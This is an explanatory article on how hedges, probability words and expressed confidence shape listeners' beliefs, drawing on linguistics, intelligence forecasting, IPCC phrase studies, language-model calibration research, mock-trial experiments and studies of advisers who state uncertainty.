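# How a model's hedging and expressed confidence shape what users come to believe

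## What a hedge is and what a listener should make of it

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "possibly" or "I'm not sure, but". A strengthener, such as "undoubtedly" or "I'm sure", signals certainty. A claim with neither is a plain statement. Someone asked for the capital of Mauritania can give the same answer in all three ways: "I think it's Nouakchott", "It's definitely Nouakchott" or "The capital is Nouakchott". A listener who doesn't know the answer has only the wording, and whatever they know about the speaker, to decide how much to believe it.

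Linguists and psychologists studied hedges decades before chatbots existed. The subject now matters in practice to anyone who asks a chatbot for facts, because the large language model behind it can sound sure when it is wrong. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles to identify. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

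Researchers distinguish three quantities. Expressed confidence is how sure the wording of an answer makes the speaker sound. Model confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer being right, which researchers can read from its internal outputs or elicit separately. User confidence is the probability a user assigns to the answer being right. Most of the experiments vary expressed confidence and measure the effect on user confidence.

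### Four things a hedge can be about

The term "hedge" entered linguistics in the early 1970s, and at first it had little to do with doubt. George Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, studied categories with blurred edges. People rank robins as better examples of birds than chickens, and chickens as better examples than penguins. He observed that "A penguin is sort of a bird" sounds true or nearly so, while "A robin is sort of a bird" sounds false, because a robin is clearly a bird. He modelled this with fuzzy sets, in which a thing belongs to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. On his rough scale, a man of 5 feet 9 inches is tall to degree 0.55 and very tall to degree 0.2. Lakoff defined hedges as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", which includes "very" as well as "sort of".

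*Hedging*, a literature survey from Viadrina, a German university, describes two ways later linguists changed the term. Many dropped the intensifiers and kept only the weakening expressions. They also extended the term to cover a speaker's commitment to a whole statement. In a 1982 study of how physicians talk to each other, Prince, Frader and Bosk distinguished "His feet were sort of blue", which makes the content less precise, from "I think his feet were blue", which keeps the content precise but weakens the speaker's commitment to it. The difference matters for anyone who wants to assign probabilities to hedges, because a person who calls a penguin "sort of a bird" is not expressing uncertainty about penguins.

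For a listener who has to decide what to do next, a finer division is useful. Suppose the question is whether a drug will help with migraine. A hedge in the answer can be about:

- The claim. "It may or may not work for you; it helps about half of the people who take it." The uncertainty lies in the world, and a better-informed speaker would report the same odds.
- The speaker's own knowledge. "I'm not sure, but I think it's a migraine drug." Somebody else does know, and the listener can look it up.
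- The speaker's reliability in general. "I can make mistakes, so check with a pharmacist." A notice like this is the same on every answer. It can lower trust across the board, but it can't help a listener tell the good answers from the bad ones.
- The division of expert opinion. "Neurologists disagree about whether it prevents attacks." Looking it up will turn up more disagreement, and the listener has to ask how the experts split and why. If the experts in fact mostly agree, the hedge creates false balance, the presentation of two sides as evenly matched when the evidence strongly favours one.

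An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but" places the doubt in the subject matter, while a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" places it in the speaker. People may react differently to the two in an AI's answer. Listeners also mistake one kind of hedge for another. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025), a news report, describes a University of Essex study of more than 4,000 UK residents, which found that some of the phrases the UN's climate panel uses for likelihood made people think scientists were "divided". Some hedges express politeness rather than doubt. Ulmer and colleagues note that people hedge more when they speak to a manager, a teacher or a parent. A listener who mistakes this politeness for ignorance will believe the speaker too little.

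### Words as loose measures of probability

A listener who correctly understands that a hedge is about how likely a claim is to be true may still misjudge the probability the speaker has in mind. In a classic example from March 1951, the Board of National Estimates, which wrote intelligence forecasts for the US government, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65/35 in favour of an attack, but the chairman had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

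Kent and a colleague drew up a table to fix the meanings. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10. They gave "possible" no odds, and nobody was to modify it with "serious" or "distinctly". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought this precision was bogus, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by another intelligence writer, David Wark, found general agreement on "probable" and its near equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

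The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, adopted a fixed vocabulary for probability. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers interpret these terms as the panel defines them. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community and showed each 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some with the probability word altered. The volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors intended, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with it. One group saw only the sentences, another could open the panel's glossary with a click, and two more saw a numerical range next to each phrase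 in the text.

| Phrase | Panel's meaning | Median reading, words only | Median reading, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The "words only" column combines the groups with and without a glossary, since the glossary helped only slightly. Readers took the extreme phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Individual readings also varied widely around the medians, and a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Adding numbers to the text cut the share of estimates outside the panel's ranges from 53% to 41%, which still leaves a lot of misreading. The negative phrases were probably harder to read partly because three of the six sentences contained a second negation ("It is very unlikely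 that hot extremes ... will not continue").

The pattern has also held outside Illinois. When the researchers tested the phrases on some 10,000 people in 24 countries, 27% read them as the panel intended, and 40% did when the phrases came with numbers, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

Budescu and colleagues call the problem an "illusion of communication": people assume that everyone else reads the words as they do. They also explain that organisations keep using words instead of numbers because people writing a report may disagree about a number and still all agree to "likely". Kent's Board had done much the same with "serious possibility", apparently without noticing that its members disagreed about the number.

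### How language models read the same phrases

Language models learn probability words from human text, so one might expect them to use these words roughly as people do. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* with 94 people, 10 models and 14 phrases. Participants read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and estimated the probability from Maria's point of view. The researchers scored each response by the share of people who picked the same number for that phrase. Always giving the most popular number would score 27.6%. Individual people averaged 17.6%, and GPT-4 scored 24.4%. Seven of the ten models scored higher than the typical person.

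The models did worse when the researchers swapped in trivia that was clearly true or clearly false and asked again how sure the speaker was. The truth of the statement should not affect the answer, but the six best models rated the speaker's certainty 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. That gap was much larger than the one people showed, and for the word "possible" it reached 49.5 points. The same effect can appear in ordinary writing. In June 2024 ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". For human-caused climate change, it wrote that scientists "conclude"; for a link between vaccines and autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible" link. Those headlines may be preferable, but they report the model's belief instead of the scientists'.

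Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, ran a simpler test on 19 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They presented 11 phrases on their own and compared the probabilities the models gave with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models as a group ranked the phrases in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For phrases in between, the models gave somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was again at "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. Some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to a half, so the human average describes few readers. Still, if a model writes "possible" for something it rates as even odds, many users will infer a lower probability.

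Turning numbers into words is harder for the models. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models the output of a simulated forecasting system and asked for the phrase that fitted best. Most of the models were small, but one was GPT-5.4. They generally chose the same phrase each time they saw the same forecast, but sometimes used a weaker phrase for a higher probability. They were also worse at describing how uncertain the forecast was than how likely the event was.

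Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether the phrases a model attaches to its own answers indicate how likely those answers are to be right. They compiled the probabilities people assign to 115 phrases, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer test questions using such phrases, and used those probabilities to predict which answers were right. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, they were worse than chance. A listener who gives the words their ordinary meaning will often judge a model's answers fairly well, but will sometimes judge them badly without any way of noticing.

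### What a rational listener does

A listener can also interpret a hedge by the speaker's record instead of by the ordinary meaning of the words. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It says "I'm sure" on 50 of them and gets 45 right, and it says "I'm not sure" on the other 50 and gets 30 right. A listener who knows this record, and nothing else about the questions, should give an "I'm sure" answer a 45/50 = 0.9 probability of being right and an "I'm not sure" answer a 30/50 = 0.6 probability. This assistant's "I'm not sure" answers are right more often than not, even though the phrase may suggest a 50% chance or less.

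Bayes' rule gives the same result and shows how much each phrase should change the listener's belief. The assistant is right on 75 of the 100 questions, so the listener starts with odds of 3 to 1 that an answer is right. "I'm sure" accompanies 45 of the 75 right answers (60%) and 5 of the 25 wrong ones (20%). It is three times as common with right answers, so it triples the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. "I'm not sure" accompanies 40% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so it halves the odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6. A listener with some knowledge of their own can start from different odds. If they think an answer has an even chance of being right, they should end up at 0.75 after "I'm sure" and 0.33 after "I'm not sure", as long as their own evidence and the assistant's hedging are independent once one knows whether the answer is right.

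Now suppose the assistant adds the same hedges at random. On average, 75% of the answers that come with each phrase are then right. The listener should therefore be 75% confident in an answer whichever phrase comes with it, however sincere the hedge sounds.

Very few users will ever have 100 graded answers from one assistant, sorted by phrase, but researchers can get them. Duan and colleagues built a method called VOCAL that does roughly what the rational listener does. For each phrase, it searches for the number that best predicts whether the model's answers are right.

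### Scoring the listener

Two measures capture how well a listener's confidence matches the facts, and Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, apply both to people who judge AI answers. Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of being right. To measure it, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

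ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in group − share right in group|

A listener who overreacts to the assistant's wording might assign a probability of 0.95 after "I'm sure" and 0.30 after "I'm not sure". The confident group contributes 0.5 × |0.95 − 0.90| = 0.025 to the error, and the hedged group contributes 0.5 × |0.30 − 0.60| = 0.15. The total error is 0.175, compared with zero for the rational listener.

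Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = (pairs where the right answer gets more confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

With 75 right and 25 wrong answers, there are 1,875 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 45 × 20 = 900 of them, the right answer came with "I'm sure" and the wrong one with "I'm not sure". In another 45 × 5 + 30 × 20 = 825, both answers came with the same phrase. Each of these ties counts as half, so the AUC is (900 + 412.5) ÷ 1,875 = 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The formula Steyvers and colleagues print gives ties no credit. It would give 0.48 here, which would wrongly suggest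 that the listener does worse than chance.

The overreacting listener has the same AUC as the rational one, because AUC depends only on the order of the beliefs and both listeners rank "I'm sure" above "I'm not sure". Conversely, a listener can be perfectly calibrated with no discrimination at all.

| Listener | Belief after "I'm sure" | Belief after "I'm not sure" | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
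| Knows the record | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Overreacts to the wording | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.70 |
| Ignores the wording, knows the average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Trusts everything | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Both measures need an answer key, which often doesn't exist for contested topics, where informed people disagree about the evidence, the values at stake, or both. Researchers then measure belief shift, which is how far a person's belief moves toward or away from the AI's position. Belief shift shows that the wording had an effect, but not, by itself, whether the person ended up better or worse informed.

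Even with an answer key, the calibration error doesn't show whether a listener trusts the answers too much or too little. The listener who trusts everything overestimates how likely the answers are to be right. If she checks only those she thinks are less than 80% likely to be right, she checks none and accepts all 25 wrong answers, 20 of which were hedged. Accepting a model's wrong answers is called overreliance. The overreacting listener mostly errs the other way. If he throws out every answer he thinks is more likely wrong than right, he throws out all 50 hedged answers, including 30 right ones. Rejecting right answers is called underreliance. He also trusts the other 50 slightly too much, so the assistant's wording has misled him in both directions.

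## Mock-trial witnesses who hedge or turn out to be wrong

A juror hears a stranger testify once, about events she didn't see, and has to decide how much to believe without a record of how often the witness has been right. The law lets her take the witness's manner into account. In the 1970s, lawyers in California could request an instruction that told jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor while testifying and the manner in which he testifies". In mock trials, researchers can measure the effect of manner by keeping the facts of the testimony fixed, changing only the delivery, and asking people what they believe.

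### The same testimony in two styles

In the summer of 1974, a research group taped every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, more than 150 hours in all. Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978) report in *The Power of Language* that some witnesses used many hedges ("I think", "sort of"), hesitations ("uh", "well"), intensifiers ("very", "definitely") and polite forms such as "sir", and made statements with the rising tone of a question. Poor and uneducated witnesses spoke this way most often, and women did so more than men, so the researchers called the style "powerless". Expert witnesses and well-educated professional men tended towards a "powerful" style, which has few of these features. For example, when asked how long she waited for an ambulance, a powerless witness answers that it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes, while a powerful one answers "Twenty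 minutes."

The group took a woman's testimony from a manslaughter trial and had actors re-record it in her powerless style. The same actors recorded it again with most of the powerless features removed and the facts unchanged. A second pair of tapes had a man as the witness. Ninety-six undergraduates each heard one of the four tapes, presented as evidence in a suit for damages after an ambulance and a car collided and the patient in the ambulance died shortly afterwards. The witness was the patient's friend, who had been riding in the ambulance. The students rated the witness from −5 to +5.

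| Question about the witness | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing? | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Telling the truth? | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent? | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent? | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy? | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

The students rated the powerless versions lower on all five questions for both witnesses. Nine of the ten differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, and the tenth, on how convincing the woman was, narrowly missed it. The largest drops were in how intelligent the woman seemed and how competent the man seemed. The powerless versions still scored well above zero on truthfulness, so on average the students believed the witness, but less strongly.

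*Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting*, a 1978 psychology paper by Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr, studied the two styles as part of the same project. The powerful style made the witness more credible both to participants who heard the testimony and to those who read it. The two papers aren't independent evidence, and both measured the reactions of individuals rather than of juries after deliberation.

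The facts were the same on every tape, so differences in accuracy can't explain the lower ratings. In a real courtroom, the penalty would presumably fall mostly on poor and uneducated witnesses, who may say "I think" out of habit. A rational listener would ignore hedges added out of habit, just as they would ignore the assistant's random hedges in the earlier example.

### Taking the bundle apart

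The experiment shows that the powerless style as a whole makes a witness less credible, but it does not show that hedges do. The woman's powerless tape had 22 hedges against 2 in the powerful version, but it also had 73 hesitations (roughly one every eight seconds) against 13 and 35 intensifiers against none, and it ran two minutes longer. Many of those intensifiers, such as "definitely", strengthen a claim. The witness who made plain statements and never insisted that she was sure was more credible than the one who often said "definitely". Conley and colleagues suggest that speakers can use such words so often that listeners stop taking the speakers seriously when they leave the words out.

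Later researchers varied the features one at a time. In *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987), which also used a simulated trial, the witness seemed most authoritative and attractive when the testimony contained few hedges and few hesitations. The two features also affected whether people thought the defendant guilty.

Hosman (1989), in *The Evaluative Consequences of Hedges, Hesitations, and Intensifiers*, added intensifiers to the design. Hedges, hesitations and intensifiers each changed how authoritative and how sociable the speaker seemed, and he found no sign that they amplified one another. He also compared each combination of the three with the full powerless style. Only two combinations differed significantly from it, and both had few hedges and few hesitations, one with many intensifiers and the other with few. Dropping the hedges but keeping the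 hesitations made no detectable difference, and intensifiers apparently weren't part of what made the style powerless. Hosman and Siltanen (2006), in *Powerful and Powerless Language Forms*, later compared four kinds of message and found that people rated speakers who used intensifiers most favourably and speakers who hedged least favourably. The thoughts that the messages prompted followed a less clear pattern.

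Blankenship and Holtgraves (2005) added hedges, hesitations or tag questions ("isn't it?") to a persuasive message, one kind at a time, and compared each version with one that had none. Each marker worsened people's opinion of the message and the speaker. Hedges therefore do some harm on their own, though hesitations probably caused a good part of the gap in the original courtroom experiment.

How much hedging hurts a speaker also depends on what she hedges. *The Effects of Hedges in Persuasive Arguments* (Durik, Britt and colleagues, 2008) compared hedges on the data in an argument with hedges on its interpretation. In an argument about student fees, for instance, a writer might say that a survey "sort of" found a majority in favour, or state the result flatly and add that it "possibly" shows support for a new gym. Hedges on data made people think less of the argument and its author, while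 hedges on interpretation did little harm. Plausibly, readers accept that an author can be unsure what a survey result means but expect her to know what the result was. If she seems unsure of that, they may conclude that she hasn't looked or hasn't understood.

The wording of a hedge also affects how persuasive it is. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can hedging make you a better communicator*, which summarises research by the marketing professor Jonah Berger, gives the example of a mechanic who will lose customers by saying a repair "might" work. Berger and his co-author found that hedges persuade best when they suggest a high likelihood and present the claim as the speaker's own view, because the speaker then seems more confident. By that account, "I think this will probably fix it" should persuade better than "this might fix it". An experiment that uses only one hedge therefore can't establish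 what hedging does in general.

### Experts who sound unsure

A listener may also react differently to a hedge from an expert. Karmarkar and Tormala (2010), in *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, gave people a favourable restaurant review by either a food critic or someone with no particular knowledge of food. The reviewer either was confident in the rating or admitted some doubt. The amateur was more persuasive when certain, but the critic was more persuasive when unsure. Their explanation was that people expect experts to be certain and amateurs to be tentative, so a doubtful critic surprises them, they read her review more closely, and its good arguments have more effect.

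This result would be good news for anyone who wants experts to be candid, and writers on persuasion have often repeated it, but it did not replicate. Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, reran one of the restaurant experiments with 1,018 people, after a journal had accepted their plan in advance. They measured the effect of certainty in standard deviations, a unit known as Cohen's d:

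| Reviewer | Gain in persuasion from sounding certain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.34 |
| Expert | 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.52 |
| Both together | 0.18 | 0.01 to 0.36 |

Certainty helped the expert, although the original theory predicted that it would hurt. In an extended version, the researchers also controlled the reason the reviewer gave for being sure or unsure. They found an overall gain of 0.25, but the reason did not have the effect they had predicted.

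These effects are small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.18 means that a randomly chosen reader of the confident review would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the doubtful one about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The effects were much larger with the courtroom tapes, as one would expect, because those tapes contained dozens of hedges and hesitations rather than a single admission of doubt.

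Expertise may still matter for how people see the speaker. In Hosman's experiments, the speaker's status changed how the language affected people's evaluations. *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* (1998) found that expertise changed how hedges affected a speaker's apparent authority. In the same experiment, expertise changed how hesitations, but not hedges, affected attitudes to the message. There is no good evidence here that experts gain influence by sounding unsure.

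### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

The simplest explanation for most of these results is that people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it by asking college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

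The later experiments showed that students preferred the extreme adviser because they thought he knew more and had been on the right side of the question more often. The second belief is about the adviser's record, and his confidence can distort how people remember it. Suppose two advisers predict that the same ten stocks will rise, and seven do. One gave each stock a 70% chance and the other gave each a 95% chance. They were on the right side equally often, but the first adviser's calibration error is zero and the second's is 0.25. A client who remembers the second adviser as right more often has misremembered the evidence she needs to see that he was overconfident. The preference for the extreme adviser was, if anything, stronger among students who said they enjoyed thinking hard.

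The heuristic can be sensible, however. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The persuasive power of knowledge*, had pairs of people confer and then try to identify a target, with money at stake for both but strong evidence given to only one. The better-informed partner tended to be more confident, and the more confident partner tended to prevail, so the pair's decision drew on the better evidence without either having to examine it. This works because partners who share a payoff have no reason to bluff. But a financial adviser looking for clients has a reason to bluff, and a witness may be sincerely sure but mistaken.

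### When an error comes to light

Jurors sometimes learn something about a witness's accuracy, usually because a lawyer catches the witness in a mistake. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which mock jurors judged witnesses who got part of their testimony wrong. Some witnesses had been confident about that part, and others had said they were unsure of it. Before the error came out, jurors found the confident witness more credible. Afterwards, the error damaged the credibility of all her testimony, including parts that nobody had challenged. It did much less damage to the witness who had been unsure, who could end up the more credible of the two.

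A rational juror could show the same pattern if she used the error to learn how well a witness's confidence predicts her accuracy, so the pattern need not mean that jurors just disliked a boastful witness. Suppose a juror thinks any witness is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful witness is right about 95% of the things she is sure of and 60% of the things she hedges. A careless witness is right 70% of the time, whether she is sure or hedges. Before any error, the juror should assign a probability of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.825 to a confident claim and 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.65 to a hedged one. She should therefore initially find a witness who is sure of everything more believable than one who hedges.

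Suppose two witnesses both get the colour of a car wrong. The first was sure of it. Careful witnesses are wrong 5% of the time when they are sure and careless ones 30%, so the chance that she is careful falls from 50% to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.30) = 14%. The juror's belief in each other detail she was sure of drops from 0.825 to 0.74. The second witness said she thought the car was blue but wasn't certain. Careful witnesses are wrong 40% of the time when they hedge and careless ones 30%, so the chance that she is careful rises from 50% to 57%. Her mistake suggests that she hedges when she is more likely to be wrong, so the juror's belief in each detail she was sure of rises from 0.825 to 0.84.

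In *The Benefits of Knowing What You Know (and What You Don't)* (Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun, 2008), mock jurors had to choose between two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. When the jurors knew nothing about either witness's accuracy, they favoured the more confident one. Once they learned about errors, they believed the witness whose confidence had matched her accuracy, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices. The researchers concluded that credibility depends on whether people think a speaker had good grounds for being as sure as she was, which is a more forgiving standard than whether she turned out to be right.

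### When the correction fails

These mock jurors had unusually good conditions for judging a witness, because the experimenters told them for free which claim was wrong, shortly after they had heard how sure the witness was. *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested people with and without this kind of help. In the first study, people could see how accurate an adviser had been, and the results agreed with Tenney's. Confidence helped accurate advisers, while confident but inaccurate advisers got low credibility ratings. In the second study, information about accuracy was either missing or cost money, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate.

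People could have bought the adviser's record, but they were less interested in doing so when the adviser was more confident. This is a serious problem for the idea that overconfidence corrects itself. Checking is most valuable when a speaker is confident but wrong, yet people felt the least need to check confident speakers. A confident adviser may never be penalized for his errors because his confidence keeps clients from discovering them.

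Even a listener who discovers the error has to connect it with how sure the speaker was, which takes some effort. *We might be wrong* (Collins and Hahn, 2019) cites research showing that children react to verbal uncertainty as early as age three, but the ability to use calibration seems to develop later. When Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011) compared adults with five- and six-year-olds, both groups considered how confident and how accurate an informant was, but only the adults marked an informant down for being confident about the wrong things. Adults got worse at this when they had to do a second task at the same time. Someone who is half listening, or who learns weeks later that a claim was false, may well remember only that the speaker seemed to know her subject.

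For overconfidence to hurt a speaker's reputation, she must also have made a claim that can be checked. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence conveyed through manner. Participants assessed potential collaborators or advisers who were either overconfident or cautious, and then learned how they had actually performed. At first, participants judged the overconfident people more favorably, whichever way they expressed their confidence. After learning the results, participants thought worse of those who had claimed in words to be good than of those who had been cautious, but they still favored those who had only looked and sounded confident. A score of five refutes the claim "I'm sure I got nine out of ten", whereas a speaker can always deny having promised anything by an upright posture and a steady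 voice.

The correction therefore works only if a listener can see how sure the speaker was of a particular claim, and still remembers this when she learns whether the claim was true. One confident error is enough to cast doubt on a speaker. To credit a speaker for hedging well, the listener must also see her make confident claims that turn out to be true, because someone who hedges every sentence will have hedged all her errors too.

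Often the truth never comes out, and Collins and Hahn describe how listeners then judge a speaker by how plausible the claims seem. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a stranger is reliable and always reports the truth, and a 50% chance that the stranger is useless and answers yes or no at random. The stranger reports something that the listener considers only 10% likely. A reliable source would report it 10% of the time and a useless one 50% of the time, so the chance that the stranger is reliable falls from 50% to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.50) = 17%. If the listener had considered the report 90% likely, the chance would have risen to 64%. Each step is rational given what the listener believes, but over time she will come to trust people who agree with her and discount those who could have corrected her.

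Collins and Hahn found no clear evidence that hedging protects a speaker who reports something surprising. In six experiments, some with the outcome known and some without, unlikely claims lowered the speaker's perceived reliability whether or not the speaker hedged with "I suspect that" or "I might be wrong, but I think".

This seems to conflict with Tenney's finding that jurors forgive an error the witness was unsure about. The results may differ because people were judging different things. Collins and Hahn asked how reliable the speaker was, and if reliability means the share of a speaker's claims that are true, a hedged mistake still counts as a mistake. Tenney's jurors had to decide whether to believe the rest of a witness's testimony, which depends partly on whether she can tell what she knows from what she doesn't. Listeners can't judge that ability from a speaker who says "I might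 be wrong" once, about one surprising claim.

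## Advisers and statisticians who state their uncertainty

A speaker who says "I might be wrong" expresses doubt about herself without saying how much. She can also put the uncertainty into the claim, as a forecaster does by giving a team a 57% chance of winning, or a statistician does by printing a range next to an estimate. Many experts fear that people will trust them less if they do this. The experiments suggest that the loss of trust is usually small and depends a good deal on the wording.

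### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguish an uncertain adviser from uncertain advice. An adviser who says "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" doubts herself but makes a firm prediction, while one who says "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" gives uncertain advice but shows no doubt about the 57%. Earlier research on the confidence heuristic had shown that people like confident speakers, but had not established whether they dislike uncertain advice.

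The two researchers ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of them, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. For each game, they got advice from a different adviser. The advice was always good, because the researchers took it from well-calibrated betting markets. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). An economist who produces population projections quotes many of the results in a blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022).

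| Wording | Rating compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" | Lower |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | No lower |
| "The teams will score between 197 and 217 points" | No lower |
| "I am 57% confident that the Cubs will win" | The same |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |

"Probably" is an odd exception, since it means much the same as "more likely". One guess is that listeners hear "more likely" as a comparison of the two teams and "probably" as the adviser hedging her own prediction.

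It makes sense that people preferred "57%" to "will win", since sports fans know that nobody can be certain of a result. If teams with a 57% chance win 57% of their games, an adviser who says "57%" has a calibration error of zero, while one who says each team "will win" has an error of 0.43.

In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisers. When one made a flat prediction and the other gave an approximate probability, most chose the one who gave the probability, whether she came first (83.8%) or second (82.4%). The comparison may have strengthened this preference, because a flat prediction looks more like an overclaim next to a more careful one, and people who ask for advice usually hear only one answer at a time.

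Gaertig and Simmons's conclusion that advisers have no realistic incentive to be overconfident seems too strong. People may penalise a claim of complete certainty about a ball game and still reward an inflated probability. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that participants liked probabilities such as 73% or 85% better than probabilities near 50%. An adviser whose honest estimate is 57% could therefore gain by saying 85%, at least until somebody checked her record. This fits the earlier finding that students preferred a financial adviser who gave extreme probabilities.

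### Acting on the advice

Because people can like an adviser and still ignore her advice, Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured whether people followed advice. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In a typical study, people predicted how many points two American football teams would score in total. They then saw a statistical model's forecast and chose whether to submit the model's forecast or their own for a cash bonus. Some saw only the model's best guess, such as 45 points. Others also saw that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

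The interval made people slightly more likely to choose the model's number. This difference appeared in nine of the ten studies on sport, was statistically significant in five, and averaged about 3 percentage points. Two further studies, on COVID-19 deaths and on other people's survey answers, found a difference in the same direction.

People may be using the interval to check their own guesses. Someone who predicted 70 points, and learns that the model gives a low probability to anything above 60, may decide her number is unreasonable. That helped most participants, because the model was usually more accurate than they were. But the researchers also gave some people deliberately poor forecasts, and the interval's effect did not depend on the quality of the advice. An interval can apparently make bad advice a little more persuasive too, and so add to overreliance.

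### Ranges around official statistics

An adviser can hardly be blamed for giving odds on tonight's game, since nobody can know the score in advance. But readers may expect a statistics office to know how many people were out of work last spring, because that number is a fact. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people on how readers react to uncertainty about such facts.

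In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. In the unemployment text, one group read that an estimated 1,484,000 people were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate without the range, but read that there was some uncertainty around it and that "it could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.52 without any statement of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the verbal statement made a significant difference. It also reduced trust in the writers of the report, from 4.55 to 4.19, while trust in them was 4.58 with the range.

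Readers of the verbal statement also thought the number was more uncertain than readers of the range did. They had some reason to, because the range extends only 5% either side of the estimate, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" could mean 5% or 30%. The researchers add that people can reasonably trust a number less if they hadn't previously considered that it might be uncertain. Trusting the number less is therefore not always a mistake by the reader, or a reason to leave the uncertainty unstated.

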